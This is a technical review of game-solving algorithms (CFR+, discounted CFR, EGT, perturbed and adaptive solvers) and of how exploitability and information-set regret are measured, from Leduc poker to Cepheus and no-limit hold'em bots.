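Unlike CFR, CFR+ resets every negative regret total to zero after each iteration, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it starts to do well. CFR+ also gives later iterations more weight in the average strategy. The weight of iteration $t$ was originally proportional to $t$, but Brown and Sandholm found that $t^2$ worked better. The best known convergence bound for CFR+ is twice as large as the one for CFR, but in practice CFR+ usually converges much faster.

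Resetting negative totals does not reduce a large positive total on the wrong action, an error that can persist at rarely reached information sets. Brown and Sandholm's Discounted CFR shrinks the old totals. After iteration $t$, it multiplies positive regret totals by $t^{3/2}/(t^{3/2}+1)$, negative ones by one half, and the strategy totals by $(t/(t+1))^2$. They compared it with CFR+ on four no-limit poker subgames from Libratus and on a five-card Goofspiel in which the players know the order of the prizes. Discounted CFR had two to three times lower exploitability in most of the poker runs and matched CFR+ in Goofspiel.

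They did not measure information-set regret, and there is reason to doubt that discounted CFR would do well on it. The multiplier for positive totals quickly approaches 1, and the product of all the multipliers is about one ninth, so a positive regret from the first iteration keeps about a ninth of its original size however long the program runs. New regrets at an information set can shrink by far more than a factor of nine if the opponent soon starts to avoid it.

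The excessive gap technique (EGT) is a first-order method that uses smoothed best responses. An exact best response can jump from one action to another when the opponent's strategy changes slightly, which makes it hard to improve a strategy in small steps. EGT therefore adds a reward for mixing actions. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, derive the resulting strategy at each information set:

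$$\hat\sigma(a)\propto e^{\,v(a)/\beta},$$

where $v(a)$ is the action's counterfactual value and $\beta$ is the amount of smoothing. EGT reduces the smoothing step by step while maintaining a condition that keeps NashConv below a fixed multiple of it. NashConv therefore falls at least as fast as $1/T$.

This formula suggests why EGT plays poorly at rarely reached decisions. Suppose that folding loses 22 more chips than calling, but chance and the opponent allow play to reach the decision only once in a million games. The counterfactual values then differ by 0.000022. With $\beta=0.001$, the formula gives folding a probability of 0.49, so the player loses almost 11 chips on average whenever the decision arises, compared with always calling.

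The perturbed versions of CFR+ and EGT give every action a forced probability $\xi$. At an information set with $n$ actions, the solver chooses probabilities $\hat\sigma(a)$ as usual, and the strategy it actually plays is

$$\sigma(a)=\xi+(1-n\xi)\,\hat\sigma(a).$$

With two actions and $\xi=0.01$, for example, a decision to always call becomes a strategy that calls 99 per cent of the time. The solver then compares these mixtures instead of single actions, which adds almost no work. The opponent's forced probabilities keep every information set reachable. If these probabilities raised the weight of the folding decision from one in a million to one in a thousand, EGT's formula would put almost all the free probability on calling.

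### How to read a convergence plot

Researchers usually plot the error of a solver's strategy against the amount of computation, $T$, with logarithmic scales on both axes. An error proportional to $1/T$ appears as a straight line that falls by a factor of ten whenever the computation grows tenfold. An error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ appears as a line half as steep. If one solver is always three times faster than another, its curve is the same but shifted to the left.

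*Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2024) plots computation on a linear axis, up to ten million iterations. On this axis, a $1/T$ curve drops steeply at the left edge and then looks almost flat, much like the curve of a solver that has stopped improving, although its error still halves between five and ten million iterations.

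The amount of work in an iteration varies between solvers. When Brown and Sandholm replaced the update rule in discounted CFR with a more complicated one called NormalHedge, exploitability fell faster per iteration in two of the poker subgames. But each iteration took five times as long, so the solver was slower overall. Kroer and colleagues count traversals of the game tree instead of iterations, because EGT needs more traversals per iteration than CFR+. EGT also has to calculate exponentials when it updates a player's strategy, but they found that this took an insignificant share of the time.

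A curve can describe either the average strategy or the last one, and the choice can matter more than the algorithm. In the two-move game, CFR plays at random in the first round and correctly in every later round. After 100 rounds, the same run gives four different results:

| Strategy measured | NashConv |
|---|---|
| Average, all rounds equal | 0.03 |
| Average, round $t$ weighted by $t$ | 0.0006 |
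| Average, round $t$ weighted by $t^2$ | 0.000009 |
| Last round only | 0 |

In some games CFR's strategies keep cycling and only their average converges, so the last round's strategy is not always the best choice. The averaging weights matter in large games too. Kroer and colleagues found that, on endgames Libratus had faced, a version of EGT with larger steps beat a CFR solver that used CFR+'s regret update and weighted all rounds equally. Full CFR+, which differs from that solver only in its averaging, was slightly faster than EGT.

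### Forced probabilities in Leduc poker

The two main experiments are both from 2017 and by the same three researchers. *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* tested perturbed CFR+ on Leduc poker with three and five ranks, and Kroer and colleagues tested perturbed EGT on the five-rank version. Both used forced probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, and compared the results with ordinary CFR+ and EGT.

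The exploitability plots show NashConv in the original game. The perturbed and ordinary versions of each solver follow nearly the same curve at first, but each perturbed version then levels off, at a higher error when the forced probability is larger. It must level off because the forced mistakes lower the player's payoff in the original game. In the two-move game, for instance, player 1 must choose the losing move with probability $\xi$, so NashConv cannot fall below $6\xi$.

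The plots of maximum regret look very different. With five ranks, the ordinary versions of CFR+ and EGT both had a maximum regret about two orders of magnitude higher than the perturbed solvers. With three ranks, the gap was the same for EGT and somewhat smaller for CFR+, though still more than one order of magnitude. Until the perturbed solvers levelled off, using them instead of the ordinary versions therefore greatly reduced maximum regret with almost no increase in exploitability.

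Forced probabilities between 0.005 and 0.01 worked best. With 0.05 and 0.1, the forced mistakes themselves kept the regret high, and with 0.001 the solvers took a long time to correct their play at rarely reached information sets. A rough calculation shows how strongly the two effects pull against each other:

| Forced probability | Lowest possible maximum regret in Leduc (chips) | Iterations needed to outweigh one early error |
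|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 1,100 |
| 0.005 | 0.11 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 110,000 |

The regret column uses the earlier example of a player who must fold an unbeatable pair with probability $\xi$, losing 22 chips each time. The iterations column assumes a decision reached only if the opponent takes two actions they would rather avoid. The opponent takes each action with probability $1/3$ on the first iteration, when play is random, and with probability $\xi$ afterwards. The decision's weight therefore falls from $1/9$ to $\xi^2$, so the program needs $1/(9\xi^2)$ later updates to cancel one early update of the same size per visit. Some decisions require more than two such actions and take even longer.

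The largest possible regret in Leduc has been published as both 22 and 23. The correct figure is 22 at the usual stakes, with bets of 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. A player can put at most 13 chips into the pot, and can win or lose that many only at a showdown. A player with the better hand loses the most by folding after putting in 9 chips, so the results range from −9 to 13. With the worse hand they range from −13 to 9, which is also a difference of 22 chips. With a forced probability of 0.01, the lowest possible maximum regret is one hundredth of this, so the method can reduce maximum regret by a factor of about 100 at most.

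Kroer and colleagues tuned the amount of smoothing for EGT by running the ordinary version for 20 iterations at each of five settings and choosing the best, then used that setting for the perturbed versions too. Any bias from this would favour ordinary EGT, so tuning does not explain the advantage of the perturbed solvers. A more serious limitation is that all of this evidence comes from two sizes of one game.

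### Average regret over information sets

Bernasconi and colleagues tested more games, but reported the average of the information-set regrets instead of the maximum. They also wanted a solver that converges to an exact EFPE, which is impossible with a fixed forced probability. Their method works through a series of modified games. Each one has a forced probability for every action and an entropy term in the payoffs, which rewards mixing and ensures that the game has only one equilibrium. The program moves partway towards that equilibrium, weakens both modifications, and continues from the strategy it has reached. They proved that the last strategy converges to an EFPE if the entropy term vanishes fast enough compared with the forced probability.

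They used a small matrix game to show why the order matters. The column player pays the row player the amount shown:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Row 2** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Row 3** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses row 1 two thirds of the time and row 2 otherwise. The column player chooses column 2 two thirds of the time and can divide the remaining third between columns 1 and 3 in any proportion. Column 3 is better than column 1 if the row player ever chooses row 3 by mistake, so the only EFPE assigns it the whole third. If the forced probability vanishes before the entropy term, the entropy term splits the third equally between columns 1 and 3, and the method ends at the wrong equilibrium.

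Exploitability and information-set regret are both zero for every split, so neither reveals this error. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the EFPE directly. Their method came more than ten times closer to it than CFR and EGT, the next best solvers.

On the larger games, they compared their method with ordinary CFR, ordinary EGT and both perturbed solvers, which used forced probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001. Their method had the lowest average regret in Kuhn poker, both sizes of Leduc and three-card Goofspiel. It also had the lowest NashConv in the poker games, by two orders of magnitude in Leduc with five ranks.

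The two measures disagreed in a game designed for the purpose, a longer version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player should always end the game immediately. Ordinary CFR had a NashConv about a hundred times lower than any other solver's, but the new method had the lowest average regret. Only the first decision affects the payoff in equilibrium. CFR had learned that decision very accurately, while the new method had also learned to play the rest of the game.

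The published settings for this method need correction before anyone can repeat the experiment. Stage $k$ lasts $1.001^k$ iterations and has a forced probability of $(1-10^{-4})^k$. After ten million iterations, or about 9,200 stages, the forced probability is still 0.4, which is impossible for a player with three actions. The small errors in the plots suggest that the program used a faster schedule.

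An average can give a different picture from a maximum. Here are the two Kuhn profiles from earlier, random play and the near-equilibrium in which player 1 occasionally passes with the king and then folds it:

| Profile | Exploitability | Average regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players act at random | 0.458 | 0.573 | 1.5 |
| Near-equilibrium, but player 1 folds the king | 0.0004 | 0.250 | 3 |

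The average ranks the profiles sensibly, because the second has only one serious mistake and random play has many. But in a large game, one serious mistake may barely change the average. In Leduc with five ranks, a regret of 22 chips at one information set adds only 0.028 to it. Even with an average of 0.001, the regret at a single decision could be as high as 0.78 chips.

Unlike the maximum, the average regret can even be lower than exploitability. Suppose player 1 gives up one chip at the opening decision in Leduc, whichever of the five cards they hold, and neither player makes any other mistake. The average regret is $5/780$, or about 0.006, but player 1 loses a chip in every hand and exploitability is 0.5.

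Average regret also depends on which information sets the program counts. Bernasconi and colleagues list 57 for each player in three-card Goofspiel, while Ren and colleagues list 273. The difference is the 216 forced bids at the end of the game. Including them would make the average regret of the same strategies almost five times lower.

Maximum information-set regret does not show how many information sets have high regret. It can also jump between iterations when a different decision becomes the worst. Plotting it alongside exploitability would distinguish a solver that makes a single bad decision from one that plays badly throughout the late game.

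### Lowering the forced probability during a run

*Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* suggests starting with a large forced probability, for speed, and reducing it over time, for accuracy. The right rate is hard to choose. If the probability falls too quickly, the solver may not correct its play at rarely reached information sets, and if it falls too slowly, the error may level off as before.

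RTCFR+, the solver by Ren and colleagues, adds a small term to each action's value that pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy. After a set number of iterations, the current strategy becomes the new reference. The pull prevents cycling, so the last strategy converges and the solver does not need to average strategies across iterations. Each time the reference changes, the solver also applies the threshold rule described earlier, lowering the forced probability only if the maximum regret is small enough.

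In Leduc with five ranks, the forced probability starts at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.5, and each reduction halves both. Seven reductions bring the forced probability to about 0.0008 and the threshold to 0.004. In three-card Goofspiel, each reduction is only 5 per cent, so going from 0.1 to below 0.001 takes 90 reductions.

Ren and colleagues compared RTCFR+ with CFR+, EGT and RegOMWU, which uses multiplicative updates and an entropy term. They ran ordinary and perturbed versions of the last three, and an adaptive version of RegOMWU based on the work of Bernasconi and colleagues. RTCFR+ had the lowest NashConv, which fell at a rate close to $1/T$. The perturbed versions of the older solvers reduced maximum regret only slightly, except in Kuhn poker.

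The results for RTCFR+ with a fixed forced probability agree with those from 2017. With a probability of 0.1, maximum regret fell quickly but NashConv stayed high. With 0.001, maximum regret fell slowly, and in three-card Goofspiel not at all. The best compromise was 0.01. The adaptive version did well on both measures in all seven games, although its maximum regret fluctuated, partly because each reduction of the forced probability changes the equilibrium the solver is approaching.

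The adaptive solver's most striking result was in Liar's Dice with six faces, the game with the most leaves, where it reached a maximum regret below $10^{-10}$ and a NashConv comparable to that of the ordinary solvers. This is probably due more to the game than to the method. Ren and colleagues attribute the fast convergence to a strict equilibrium, in which any deviation makes a player worse off. CFR's last strategy converges in such games without modification, and their best settings for Liar's Dice removed the pull towards a reference altogether, leaving CFR+ with a shrinking forced probability, measured at its last strategy.

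### Which solver leads, and what could change the order

| Comparison | Games | Lowest exploitability | Lowest information-set regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games* | Leduc, 3 and 5 ranks | Nearly equal, until perturbed CFR+ levels off | Perturbed CFR+ (maximum) |
| Kroer and colleagues, perturbed EGT | Leduc, 5 ranks | Nearly equal, until perturbed EGT levels off | Perturbed EGT (maximum) |
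| Kroer and colleagues, large games | Libratus endgames | CFR+, slightly ahead of EGT | Not measured |
| Brown and Sandholm | Poker subgames, 5-card Goofspiel | Discounted CFR, level with CFR+ in Goofspiel | Not measured |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | Kuhn, Leduc | Their method | Their method (average) |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | Long rock-paper-scissors | CFR | Their method (average) |
| Ren and colleagues | Seven games | RTCFR+ | Adaptive RTCFR+ (maximum, one-step) |

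The evidence that forced probabilities reduce regret is strong, because the effect appears in three solvers and the reason for it is clear. It is less certain that adaptive RTCFR+ outperforms the older perturbed solvers. Ren and colleagues ran perturbed CFR+ and EGT only with a forced probability of 0.001, the value that had been too small in 2017, but they tuned their own solver for each game, including its starting value, threshold and rate of reduction. A fair test would also run the older solvers at 0.005 and 0.01.

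Their way of counting computation also favours RTCFR+. They count one tree traversal per iteration for RTCFR+, two for CFR+ and three for EGT. In Liar's Dice, RTCFR+ without a forced probability differs from CFR+ only in which strategy it returns. The extra traversal for CFR+ is presumably for computing the average, but a program can do that by passing over each player's own strategy, and Kroer and colleagues found that such passes took little computation compared with traversing the game tree. Without the extra traversal, the CFR+ curve would move to the left by a factor of two, which would matter in a close comparison but would not overturn a lead of several orders of magnitude.

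The solvers' ranking can also depend on when they stop. Brown and Sandholm tested linear CFR, which weights each iteration by its number. In poker subgames where a player can lose far more than is already in the pot, it was well ahead of CFR+ at first, but CFR+ appeared to do better in the long run. They ran the solvers for up to 32,768 iterations but argue that the range from 100 to 1,000 matters most, because people usually stop there. When a perturbed solver is compared with its ordinary version, stopping late favours the ordinary one on exploitability, because the perturbed one has levelled off by then.

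Regret figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Ren and colleagues use one-step regret and the others do not, but in Leduc, where a player makes at most four decisions in a hand, this changes the maximum by at most a factor of four. The figures depend much more on whether a player may deviate to strategies that give an action less than the forced minimum probability. The 2017 experiments evidently allowed such deviations, because the regret levelled off at a value that depended on the forced probability. The figure of $10^{-10}$ for Liar's Dice is possible only if the forced probability had become tiny or the program excluded these deviations.

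The minimum probability of $10^{-15}$ that Ren and colleagues gave to the unperturbed solvers can distort the regret, as the earlier Kuhn example showed, but it rarely applies to CFR+. If there are two actions and iteration $t$ has weight $t^2$, an action that CFR+ plays only in the first, random iteration still has an average probability of about $1.5/T^3$ after $T$ iterations. This is $1.5\times10^{-9}$ after 1,000 iterations and approaches the minimum only after about 100,000. Until then, the beliefs at avoided information sets come largely from the solver's earliest and worst iterations. These odd beliefs may explain part of the high maximum regret of CFR+.

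None of these experiments repeats the measurement with other forced probabilities, which would show how much of the regret comes from the beliefs.

More recent comparisons mostly concern exploitability. Fu and colleagues used it to compare ways of compressing a poker game, giving each method the same memory and number of updates. Ganzfried (2026) and Rudolph and colleagues (2026) also judged their solvers by how much players could gain by deviating. An equal memory limit is a useful addition to the usual rules for comparing solvers, because in large games a solver often runs out of memory before it runs out of time.

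## Evidence from large games: exact and estimated exploitability

Full-size poker has so many information sets that most solvers cannot store a strategy for it. Developers usually solve a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, and use the solution to play the full game. The strategy then has one exploitability figure in the abstraction and another in the full game. The solver reduces the figure for the abstraction, but real opponents can take advantage of any weakness the strategy has in the full game.

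An abstraction can merge information sets, so that a player treats a jack and a queen alike, or it can remove actions, such as most of the possible bet sizes. A finer abstraction merges or removes less. Developers long assumed that finer abstractions gave stronger strategies. In the early years of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, the team that solved the largest abstraction generally won.

### When a finer abstraction gives a weaker strategy

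Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested this assumption on Leduc poker with three ranks, where they could compute everything exactly. In most of their card abstractions, a player learns only whether the shared card matches their own. The coarser abstractions also merge some of the private cards. They solved each abstraction and computed player 1's one-sided loss in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet (two chips) per hand:

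| Private cards player 1 can tell apart | Player 2's view of the game | Player 1's loss |
|---|---|---|
| King from the rest | Same as player 1's | 272.2 |
| All three | Same as player 1's | 359.9 |
| All three, with the exact shared card | All three, but only match or no match | 491.0 |
| None | Full game | 219.3 |
| All three | Full game | 55.2 |

Letting both players tell a jack from a queen increased the loss by a third. Giving player 1 a complete view of the game while player 2 kept a restricted one increased it further. Player 1 did better without knowing their own card before the shared card appeared, as long as the solver allowed player 2 every real strategy. In a no-limit version, adding a bet size also increased the loss, from 238.0 when the only bet was all of a player's chips to 373.3 when both players could also bet the size of the pot.

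An abstraction can have many equilibria, so the solver might have found a bad one. Waugh and colleagues checked this by finding the least exploitable equilibrium of each card abstraction. The finer abstraction's equilibrium still lost 357.7, compared with 272.2 for the coarser abstraction's.

They illustrate the cause with a small matrix game, in which the column player pays the row player the amount shown:

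| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player should choose B with probability 8/9, which guarantees about 5.33. Suppose an abstraction leaves the column player only a and b. Any strategy that chooses B with probability at least 5/8 is then optimal for the row player, and these strategies guarantee between 3.75 and 5.33 in the full game. Adding c leaves a single optimal strategy, which chooses B with probability 6/11 and guarantees only 3.27. This is because c makes B less attractive, while the abstraction still lacks d, the action that punishes A.

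Refinement is safe in one case, when the abstraction leaves the opponent unrestricted. The solver then maximizes the payoff that the player can guarantee in the real game, and a larger choice of strategies cannot lower that maximum. But the solver also has to represent the opponent's whole side of the game, which usually does not fit in memory.

Waugh and colleagues expected the same failures in larger poker games. To find out, someone had to compute a best response in one.

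### An exact best response in limit hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed exact exploitability for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the ordinary tree walk would have taken years. Their method gives the same answer as that walk but avoids repeating work.

The main saving comes from avoiding repeated lookups of the opponent's strategy. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. The ordinary walk looks up the opponent's strategy again for each pair the best responder might hold, even though the opponent cannot see those cards and acts the same way whichever they are. The new walk follows only public events, which are the bets and the shared cards. On the way down, it carries a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the opponent might hold. On the way up, it returns a list of values, one for each hand the best responder might hold. At the best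 responder's decisions, it picks the best action for each hand separately. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation 110 times faster.

The second saving is at the showdown. With five shared cards on the table, each player has 1,081 possible hands, so there are over a million pairs to compare. If the program sorts the hands by strength, a running total gives the probability that the opponent holds a weaker hand. The opponent cannot hold a card that the best responder has, so the program subtracts every opposing hand that contains either of the best responder's two cards. It then adds back the one hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This made the evaluation 7.7 times faster.

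The third saving comes from merging deals that differ only in how the suits are labelled, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. If the three savings multiply, they reduce the work by a factor of about 18,000. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces that take about four and a half minutes each, for a total of 76 days on one processor or just over a day on 72.

### Competition programs under exact measurement

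With the cooperation of the programs' developers, Johanson and colleagues measured seven entrants in the 2010 competition. Rockhopper had finished highest of the seven, so they also listed each program's result against it, both in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g):

| Program | Exploitability | Result against Rockhopper |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
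| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6.IRO | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, yet neither beat it. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399 mbb/g, lost only 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper and won the 2010 event for total winnings against all the entrants. The other six programs' results against Rockhopper follow the order of their exploitability, except that two neighbouring pairs are swapped. Exploitability was therefore clearly related to results in this small group, but it did not determine who won.

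The match results also show that an ordinary opponent exploits only a small part of a program's weakness. Rockhopper won about 3 mbb/g against Hyperborean.IRO, where a best response would have won 135, and 77 mbb/g against Littlerock, where a best response would have won 422.

Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with each. Two of their comparisons were strict refinements, the kind of change that had increased exploitability in Leduc, and both reduced it. Refinement could still increase exploitability with other groupings, but this is evidently not common in limit hold'em.

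When CFR ran on two abstractions of equal size, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then rose slowly and steadily, while exploitability within the abstraction kept falling. Anyone measuring only within the abstraction would miss that running the solver longer was making the strategy worse in the full game. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a learning program adapts to its training data at the expense of its performance on new cases.

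Johanson and colleagues also found that solving a game with slightly altered payoffs could produce a strategy that was less exploitable in the real game. Polaris, a program that played against human professionals in 2008, included strategies from such games, which were meant to encourage aggressive play. The strategy from a game that raised all winnings by 7 per cent had an exploitability of 227 mbb/g in the real game, against 235 for the unaltered solution of the same abstraction. In a smaller abstraction, a 4 per cent bonus reduced exploitability from 267 to 261. An exact equilibrium of the abstraction was therefore not the least exploitable strategy available within it. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the bonus may hide some of the errors that the abstraction causes.

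### Cepheus and a lifetime of poker

The program Cepheus avoided these problems by solving limit hold'em without an abstraction. *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes the calculation. The game has $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets, or $1.38\times10^{13}$ after merging equivalent suits. Storing the regrets and strategy in the usual way would have required 262 terabytes, so the researchers compressed the data and kept it on disk. They ran CFR+ on 200 computers for 68.5 days, completing 1,579 iterations and using 900 years of processor time.

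The resulting strategy, taken from the final iteration, had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, less than a hundredth of the best figure from the 2010 competition. They also computed an average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable.

The same best-response calculation shows that the game is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g to the dealer. The width of this range is the profile's NashConv.

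Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". Weakly solved means that someone has found a strategy that achieves the game's value from the opening position. To decide how close is close enough, they imagine a person who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years without a day off. This comes to about 61 million games. A single game has a standard deviation of around 5 big blinds, so luck alone can hide an average loss of up to

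$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105$$

big blinds per game at the 95 per cent confidence level. They rounded this down to a threshold of 1 mbb/g, which Cepheus narrowly meets. An opponent who played a perfect best response for the whole 70 years would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus. The standard deviation over that many games is about 39,000, so Cepheus would still have about a 6 per cent chance of finishing ahead.

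The threshold depends on how fast people play. A computer playing a thousand games a second would play this lifetime of games in 17 hours, and after a few weeks the loss would be clearly distinguishable from luck. The threshold also applies to the total loss over all games, so a strategy could meet it and still make a serious mistake in a situation that arises once in a billion hands.

### Local best response

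In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of chips they have left, and the competition version has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, too many for any rearrangement of the tree walk to cover. Researchers instead build an attacker that has access to the strategy it faces, and try to make it win as much as possible against that strategy. Because the attacker follows the rules of the game, its average winnings cannot exceed those of a best response, apart from sampling error, so they give a lower bound on exploitability.

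Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced an attacker of this kind called local best response. It keeps a probability for each of the opponent's possible hands and updates these by Bayes' rule after every action, using the opponent's actual strategy. To choose an action, it assumes that after its next move both players will check or call until the end, unless the opponent folds immediately. If the attacker bets $b$ when it has nothing to call, the estimated gain is

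$$f\,P+(1-f)\big[w\,(P+b)-(1-w)\,b\big],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $f$ is the probability that the opponent folds, and $w$ is the attacker's chance of winning if the opponent calls.

For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the attacker has an even chance of winning. Checking is worth 5. If the attacker bets 10, the opponent folds half the time, and the attacker has only a 40 per cent chance of winning when called. Betting is then worth $5+\frac12(8-6)=6$, so the attacker bets.

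Lisý and Bowling tested two versions of Hyperborean and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. They varied the bets available to the attacker and sometimes made it check or call through the first two rounds. They also tested a program that distinguishes every card but considers only a few bet sizes, with half the usual number of chips. These are the lowest and highest estimates for each program:

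| Program | Lowest estimate (mbb/g) | Highest estimate (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 496 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 390 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −819 | 2,403 |

Even after allowing for sampling error, each of the four competition programs could lose over 3,180 mbb/g, more than four times the 750 that a player loses by always folding. These were among the strongest programs available, and the top three of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/g of each other in their matches. Most of the losses came from bet sizes that the programs' own abstractions included, so Lisý and Bowling attribute the losses more to the merging of cards than to missing bet sizes.

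### Why a low estimate proves little

Judged only by its lowest estimate, 390 mbb/g, Act1 would look better than a player who always folds, but another setting of the same attacker won over eight times as much against it. Timbers and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a reason to look for a more general method.

Having more options can even make the attacker win less. It won only 574 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014 when it could use 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, but 4,675 mbb/g when it could use them only from the third round on. The attacker chooses whatever looks best immediately, so when it can bet early, it makes the opponent fold before the pot has grown, or commits its chips before it has learned enough.

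Two tests with known answers show the size of the error. A program that always calls has an exploitability of about 50 big blinds per game, because a best response waits for the last card and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to be ahead. When limited to folding or calling, the attacker won nothing from this program. It won 34 big blinds per game when it could bet from the start, and 49 when it waited until the third round to bet. In the second test, a full best response restricted to the full-card program's own few bet sizes won 90 mbb/g. Local best response, using the same bets, lost 536 mbb/g, which is useless as a lower bound because exploitability is never negative.

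Lower bounds do not show which program is least exploitable either. Act1's highest estimate was lower than those of the other three competition programs, and Lisý and Bowling describe it as the least exploitable in their experiments. But its true exploitability may be higher than Slumbot's if the attacker was better at exploiting Slumbot's weaknesses. An upper bound would settle some of these comparisons. In principle, letting the attacker see the hidden cards gives one, but it can be very loose. In the earlier Kuhn example, seeing player 1's card quadrupled player 2's best-response value.

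### Attackers that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that suits poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network that learns to estimate the value of each situation. Because the target's strategy is fixed, general reinforcement-learning methods apply. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, searches ahead from the attacker's current information set by simulating many continuations. Each simulation starts by drawing the opponent's hidden information from its exact probability distribution, given the opponent's strategy and past actions. An earlier form of the search did not use this distribution, so it might never find the best response, however long it ran.

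The network and search can be used in any two-player zero-sum game whose list of possible hidden states fits in memory. If the target's strategy is slow or reveals only its chosen actions, the attacker can use an approximate copy. The attacker's winnings against the real target are still a lower bound on the target's exploitability, though a poor copy will weaken the attacker.

A low figure can also result from training the attacker for too little time, with an unsuitable network or with a bad learning rate. We cannot tell from the figure alone whether training failed or the target is hard to exploit. Checking the attacker against targets of known exploitability, as Timbers and colleagues did in smaller games, makes a low figure more credible. The figure is still not an upper bound, because a new target may have a weakness that is harder to find.

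### Exact figures for reinforcement-learning solvers

Reinforcement-learning solvers learn from sampled games and often store a strategy in a neural network, so researchers would like to test them on games whose strategies are too large to store in a table. Researchers can still compute exact exploitability in games of moderate size, such as the five that Rudolph and colleagues' code covers. The largest of these is far bigger than Leduc poker, though limit hold'em has some 30 million times as many positions. The calculation takes about a minute, so researchers can repeat it throughout a training run. Using exact figures also keeps the attacker's skill from affecting the comparison.

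The outcome can still depend on how carefully someone tunes each solver. Walton and Lisy reproduced many published curves in OpenSpiel, but only after searching over learning rates and network sizes for several algorithms. For exploitability descent, which repeatedly improves a strategy against its current best response, they matched the published results in Kuhn poker. In larger games such as Leduc, the version that stored its strategy in a table converged as expected, while the neural-network version behaved inconsistently and sometimes failed to improve.

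*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) compares solvers at an equal number of interactions with the real game, because these may be the main expense in applications such as cyber defence. Its system learns a model of the game from real play, then trains on games simulated with that model as well as real ones. In Goofspiel with five cards, each real game supplies the starting point for five simulated ones. Measured by NashConv on five benchmark games, the system needed fewer real interactions than the same kind of solver without a model, but the reported advantage is early in training. Holeček and Lisý do not present it as a replacement for well-tuned solvers that can play unlimited games.

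One of the two training methods, magnetic mirror descent, converges to a deliberately randomized form of equilibrium, so its exploitability levels off above zero, much as it did for the perturbed solvers in Leduc poker. A comparison that stops early would not show this levelling off.

### Maximum regret at this scale

Low exploitability guarantees almost nothing about individual decisions in a game as large as limit hold'em. The earlier bound, which divides the deviation gain by the reach probability, quantifies this for Cepheus. Bets in limit hold'em are one big blind in the first two rounds and two in the last two, with at most four bets in a round. The worst possible mistake is to fold an unbeatable hand to the final raise in the largest pot, which loses 22 big blinds instead of winning 24, a regret of 46 big blinds.

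The NashConv of Cepheus is about 0.00197 big blinds, so the bound can exclude a regret of 46 big blinds, the worst mistake the rules allow, only at information sets that play reaches more than once in about 23,000 hands. The two players together make at most 23 decisions in a hand, so the reach probabilities of all the information sets add up to at most 23, and no more than about 540,000 sets can be reached that often. These are fewer than one in 500 million of the game's information sets. At each of the others, the exploitability of Cepheus is compatible with the worst mistake. Cepheus may well play sensibly at most of them, since CFR+ updated its strategy throughout the tree, but its exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g is not evidence that it does.

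A game without hidden information is strongly solved when someone has a strategy that achieves the value of every legal position. Bowling and colleagues note that this definition does not carry over to poker, because positions after the start have no unique value. A hand's value depends on how likely each opposing hand is, and so on how the opponent has played. The closest substitute for a strong solution is a low maximum information-set regret, with stated beliefs about the opponent's hand.

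Measuring maximum information-set regret in limit hold'em looks feasible, since it takes only one more walk like the one Johanson and colleagues used, storing only the largest regret so far. Defining beliefs is harder. CFR+ often gives actions zero probability, and the compression in Cepheus rounds small totals to zero, so many information sets will have no defined beliefs without forced probabilities. As in Kuhn poker, the choice of these probabilities may then determine the answer.

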